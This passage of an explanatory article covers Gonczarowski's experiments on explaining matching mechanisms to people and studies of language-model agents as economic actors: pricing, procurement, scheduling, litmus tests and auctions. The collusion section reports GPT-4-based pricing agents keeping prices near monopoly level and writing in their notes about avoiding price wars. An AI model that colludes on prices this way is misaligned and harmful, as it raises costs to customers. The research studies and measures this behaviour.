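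The full menu description, which has the elegant proof, did no better. It was harder to learn, and its details may have obscured the main point. A version of the same idea without those details produced the highest scores, 17 points higher than with almost no explanation and 9 points higher than with the textbook definition, which is mathematically equivalent. So wording matters a good deal for understanding. The gain was smaller on Prolific than at Cornell, and Gonczarowski and colleagues warn that in a real school match such an explanation might mostly help already advantaged families.

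The effect on behaviour was much smaller. Participants who were taught the menu property ranked honestly in 59% of rounds, against 48% with almost no explanation and 56% with traditional DA. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the experiment can't show that the menu property produces more honest rankings than the traditional description. Honesty in the menu property group rose from 56% in the first five rounds to 63% in the last five.

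The most common lie was to swap the two most valuable prizes. Participants failed to rank their most valuable prize first in 34% of the rounds in which they had top priority for it. This rate varied little between explanations, so it includes people who had learned how DA works. Some economists explain such choices by loss aversion, meaning that people avoid ranking a prize first if failing to get it would hurt. Loss aversion can't fully explain the choices here, because participants with top priority for a prize were guaranteed to get it if they ranked it first.

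### Does understanding make people honest?

Participants who scored above 75% on the test ranked honestly in 83% of rounds, compared with 46% for everyone else. Below the threshold, a better score made almost no difference. This pattern appeared across all five groups and in both samples, and held after controlling for demographics, attention and cognitive ability. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis.

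If understanding caused the whole gap, it would also explain why the average effects were small. In the group taught the menu property, 43% of participants scored above the threshold, compared with 5% in the group given almost no explanation. Gonczarowski and colleagues calculate that this difference should raise honesty by at most about 14 points, and the observed rise was 11.

But the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not how well participants understood them. People who think carefully may both do well on the test and rank honestly, and a short questionnaire on cognitive ability can't fully account for that. The test also came after the ten rounds, so participants may have based their answers on what they had just done. The practical questions are especially vulnerable to this, since one of them is whether to rank prizes from most to least valuable. Someone who did so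 out of habit would answer correctly without understanding the mechanism.

The abstract questions are a cleaner measure of understanding, but scores on them are only weakly linked to honest ranking. Among participants who got at least 12 of the 13 right, those who did well on the practical questions ranked honestly 88% of the time, while those who did badly did so 41% of the time. Either people who understand the logic must still work out its consequences, or the practical questions partly measure behaviour rather than understanding. An experiment that tested understanding before the rounds would help distinguish these explanations.

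Other experiments with menu descriptions have had mixed results. Katuščák and Kittsteiner, in *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler*, tested one for TTC and found more honest rankings, especially among people with high cognitive scores. They gave participants no training and did not test their understanding separately from their behaviour. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas had earlier tested menu descriptions of two simpler mechanisms. Participants were more honest in a vote where the median proposal wins, but not in a second-price auction with five bidders.

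*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) offers an explanation for the auction result. In the menu description, the others' bids set a price, and a bidder's own bid decides only whether she buys at it. She still has to bid without knowing that price, and nothing prompts her to compare one possible bid with a slightly higher or lower one. On this account, a description helps only if it makes her actual choices easier to compare. The explanation fits the data, but a null result can have many other causes.

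## Experiments on language models that make economic decisions

Some economists use language models as stand-ins for people, giving a model the instructions from a laboratory experiment to see whether it behaves as human subjects would. Gonczarowski and his co-authors study language models as economic agents in their own right. Companies have begun to use these models to set prices, and the prices affect customers whether or not a human manager would have chosen the same ones. Gonczarowski's experiments use LLM agents, which are language models with tools, notes and a task on which they act repeatedly. Researchers can return to an earlier point in an agent's run, change one thing and restart from there, which is impossible with people.

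### Two agents that keep prices high

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could not communicate and did not know how demand depended on prices. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, using two prompts that differed by a few lines. One repeated that profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices, meaning those above the equilibrium level for firms that compete only once. The first prompt led to higher prices than the second, with profits close to a monopoly's.

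The agents sometimes wrote in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such reasoning affected prices, the researchers reset runs to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, a method they call implantation. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by the same amount, so the loss of the old notes can't explain the rise.

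In a revision from March 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the competitive equilibrium and 1.92 under a monopoly. In June 2026, Fish's website still listed the study as a preprint.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025, revised January 2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested how robust this behaviour is, using a smaller open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two agents told to value future profits set prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them was told to care only about current profit, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference.

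Keppo and colleagues report that prices with five sellers were only 3% above the competitive level, but they measure this against the competitive price for two sellers. In their demand model, the competitive price for five sellers is about 1.31. The agents' lowest price at the end averaged 1.51, which is 15% higher. Adding sellers lowered prices, but not to the competitive level.

The results also depend on the model. Garra's *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again produced higher prices, but the second produced an average price below the competitive level. A warning in the instructions only partly reduced the high prices. Deducting expected antitrust damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level.

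### Three tasks with a known best answer

A pricing agent may fail to reach high profits because it can't find the right price or because it tends to compete. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's abilities and tendencies separately. The five authors include Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, a Penn State economist who also worked on the collusion study.

To measure ability, the researchers gave an agent 100 periods to learn about a simulated environment by acting in it. Each period was a new chat session, but the agent could look up past results and read its own earlier notes. The researchers generated 12 instances of each task at each of three difficulty levels and ran eight models on all of them. Since they wrote the formulas behind the environments, they could calculate how well an agent could have done and compare its actual performance with that.

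In the procurement task, the agent has a budget and must buy equipment that supports as many workers as possible. It chooses from a list of deals, such as two units of product A and three of product B for $2. Every product belongs to a category and has an effectiveness that the agent can't see. The number of workers supported is the geometric mean of the categories' total effectiveness. With two categories, totals of 4 and 9 support √(4 × 9) = 6 workers, while totals of 13 and 0 support none. After each plan, the agent learns only how many workers it supports. The hard level has 100 products in ten categories. The score is the number of workers supported by the agent's best plan, as a percentage of the most the budget could support.

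In the scheduling task, the agent must find a stable matching between workers and tasks whose preferences it can't see. On the hard level there are 50 of each, and after every proposal the agent learns up to five blocking pairs, chosen at random. Suppose worker 1 has task A, worker 2 has task B, and the feedback includes the pair of worker 1 and task B. The agent can conclude that worker 1 prefers B to A and that task B ranks worker 1 above worker 2. A final proposal scores 100 if it has no blocking pairs and 0 if it has as many as a random matching does on average.

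In the pricing task, the agent sets prices for up to ten products and sees how much each one sold and earned. It has to discover how demand responds to prices and that this response changes over time, either in one direction or in cycles. An agent that repeats the best price from the last period will always lag slightly behind the changes in demand. The agent's score is its profit over the last 50 periods as a percentage of the profit from ideal prices.

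Newer models generally did better on all three tasks. On the hard level, a linear fit of scores against release date rises by 41 points a year for procurement, 50 for scheduling and 18 for pricing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.6 on hard procurement and found the best possible plan in 8 of the 12 instances. The trends are based on only eight models, released over a year and a half, and they can't continue for long because scores are capped at 100. But the researchers can generate larger instances whenever the current ones become too easy.

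The hard scheduling scores differ most:

| Model | Score | Average length of the longest preference lists in its notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.5 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 3.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7 | 2.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3 | 2.22 |
| o4-mini | 19.8 | 2.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.1 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.9 | 1.91 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.72 |

Even GPT-5 usually fell somewhat short of a stable matching. In a random matching, a worker and a task not matched to each other have about a one in four chance of forming a blocking pair. With 50 workers and 50 tasks, that makes about 600 blocking pairs, so a matching that scores 90.5 still has nearly 60.

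The last column is a rough measure of how the agents reasoned. A note that ranks three tasks for one worker counts as a list of length three. GPT-4.1 wrote about preferences as often as GPT-5 did, but mostly in isolated comparisons, while GPT-5 combined them into longer rankings. Fish and colleagues also counted how often a proposal contained a blocking pair that the agent already knew about. Agents that repeated such mistakes less often scored much higher. This link is partly automatic, because a proposal with many blocking pairs is more likely to include one the agent already knew about.

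In pricing, the models' notes matched their behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro Preview estimated in its notes how fast the market was drifting or where it was in its cycle, and its prices closely followed the ideal ones in 10 of the 12 basic instances. GPT-5 wrote more about trying out nearby prices, and its prices adapted far less well.

In procurement, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, stayed within budget more often than the other four and left less of it unspent. Newer reasoning models also tried a wider variety of plans than older ones, but this was not clearly related to their scores. This looks like a difference in tendency, and the second half of *EconEvals* covers such differences.

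### Litmus tests for patience and equality

A litmus test measures how a model trades off conflicting goals when no answer is objectively correct. In the simplest one, the model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. At an interest rate of 5% a year, continuously compounded, $100 now is worth the same as $105.13 in a year (100 × e^0.05). A model that applied this rate consistently would take the $100 if the alternative were $105 and wait if it were $106. Fish and colleagues tried every whole-dollar amount from $101 to $120, 20 times each, and reversed the order of the options half the time. They did the same with other amounts for delays of one month, six months and five years.

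The litmus score is the interest rate that best fits the model's choices. Some rate will fit best even if the model answers at random or can't do the arithmetic, so two further scores help to show whether the number means anything:

- The reliability score measures how closely the choices follow the pattern for the best-fitting rate, which is a clean switch from taking the money now to waiting.
- For the competency score, the researchers tell the model which interest rate the user wants and count how often it chooses correctly when the amounts are close to the switching point.

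In the second test, an agent assigns tasks to four workers over 30 periods. A worker's pay depends only on the size of her task, but the company's revenue also depends on her productivity, which ranges from 1 to 19. A task of size 100 pays 100, but it brings in 1,900 if the most productive worker does it and 100 if the least productive one does. The agent's instructions are to maximise revenue and to minimise differences in total pay, but they don't specify how to weigh the two. Equalising pay reduces revenue by about 30%. The litmus score ranges from 0, if the agent pursued only equal pay, to 1, if it pursued only revenue. For the competency score, the agent pursues each goal separately.

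The researchers ran both tests on 16 models, including these eight:

| Model | Efficiency (1) or equality (0) | Competency | Reliability | Patience: interest rate | Patience: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 3.8% | 0.95 |
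| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 4.1% | 0.94 |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.69 on efficiency versus equality, while every other model scored below 0.35. The next highest score, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.33, means little because that model was poor at pursuing either goal on its own.

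Claude 4.1 Opus's results show why reliability needs its own score. The model handled each goal well separately. Every run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so its average of 0.19, which suggests a mild preference for equality, describes hardly any of them. In this test, reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation across runs. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation can barely exceed 0.5, so a reliability of 0.65 is close to the bottom of the scale. A company that tried the model once could easily misjudge what it would do next time.

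To check whether small changes to the prompt affect the patience score, the researchers reran the test on six models with 36 different names for the user. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in scores, and the names had no significant effect overall. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave answers that differed significantly by the gender a name suggested. A different name is a very mild change, however. In the collusion study, a few lines of ordinary business advice shifted prices substantially, and a litmus score might be just as sensitive to how the goals are worded.

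### How far the scores reach

The tasks have to be simple to be scored exactly, and this simplicity limits what the scores can predict. A real buyer has to deal with late deliveries and suppliers who negotiate, and real customers don't follow a formula. Fish and colleagues also point out that a score of 70 is less impressive here than on an exam. In procurement, it means getting 30% less out of the budget than was possible, which few companies with thin margins could afford.

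The researchers kept the agents basic, with neutral instructions and a few tools, to compare the models fairly. A company would probably add instructions for its own business and perhaps a way to run code, which might help a great deal with the arithmetic in procurement. The scores may therefore understate what a well-designed agent could do with the same model.

The explanations of why some models did better depend heavily on the agents' notes. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the notes faithfully describe the reasoning behind the actions. Implanting longer preference lists in a weaker agent's notes would be a more direct test. If longer lists lead to better matchings, the agent's proposals should improve.

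The researchers also looked for signs that litmus scores carry over to other settings. They compared the scores with a 2025 survey by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, in which Americans rated the political slant of models' answers. Companies whose models leaned more towards equal pay in the litmus test also had models that respondents saw as more favourable to the Democratic Party. This comparison covers only four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), whose models differ in many other ways. Similarly, OpenAI found less political bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and the GPT-5 models also leaned less towards equality in the litmus test. Both comparisons are encouraging, but neither shows that a litmus score would predict how a model would divide work in an actual company.

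All the models in *EconEvals* date from May 2024 to November 2025, and developers have released more capable ones since, so the scores are out of date as a guide to which model to use. The tests should stay useful for longer, since anyone can run them on a new model before putting it in charge of purchases or pay.

### Simple auctions for language models

Gonczarowski's research on people asks whether a simpler mechanism or a better explanation leads to more honest reports. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, asked the same about language models. Gonczarowski is not one of the authors, but they build on his work with Ashlagi and on his menu descriptions. The September version, *Engineering Simplicity*, compares a sealed second-price auction with an ascending one. Three bidders had values between $0 and $49. The table gives the average difference between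 bid and value:

| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid closer to their values in the ascending auction, which is obviously strategyproof, than in the sealed auction. In the sealed auction they bid too little, whereas people usually bid too much, so these models would be poor stand-ins for human bidders. Their most common written plan may explain the low bids. It was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays her own bid.

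Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed auction and changed only its description. With no added text, bids were on average $3.20 above or below the bidder's value. Adding that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not what she pays, reduced this gap to $1.95. Explaining what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. Both effects were statistically significant as planned comparisons, but narrowly missed the usual threshold after a correction for all 20 variations in the study. A menu description had no detectable effect, much as in the earlier experiment with people. Prompting the models to think about what their opponents would do made their bids worse.

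In deferred acceptance, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. This fell to 0.2% when they were told, in a short statement, that a rejection only sends the applicant on to her next choice. In the obviously strategyproof version, which asks applicants one question at a time, two of the models made no mistakes, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got 8% of its decisions wrong. These figures are error rates for single decisions, so they don't show whether the sequential version works better than a full ranking.

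In Gonczarowski's experiment with people, the best explanation improved understanding much more than behaviour. With language models, the bids improved, but the written plans showed no sign of better understanding. None of the 600 plans written after the statement about winning and paying repeated its point. A model may use an idea without writing it down, so the plans aren't conclusive evidence of what it understood.

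Zhu and colleagues chose these four older models because they still made enough mistakes to study. More capable models already bid close to their values in the sealed auction, so a simpler format could improve their bids only a little.
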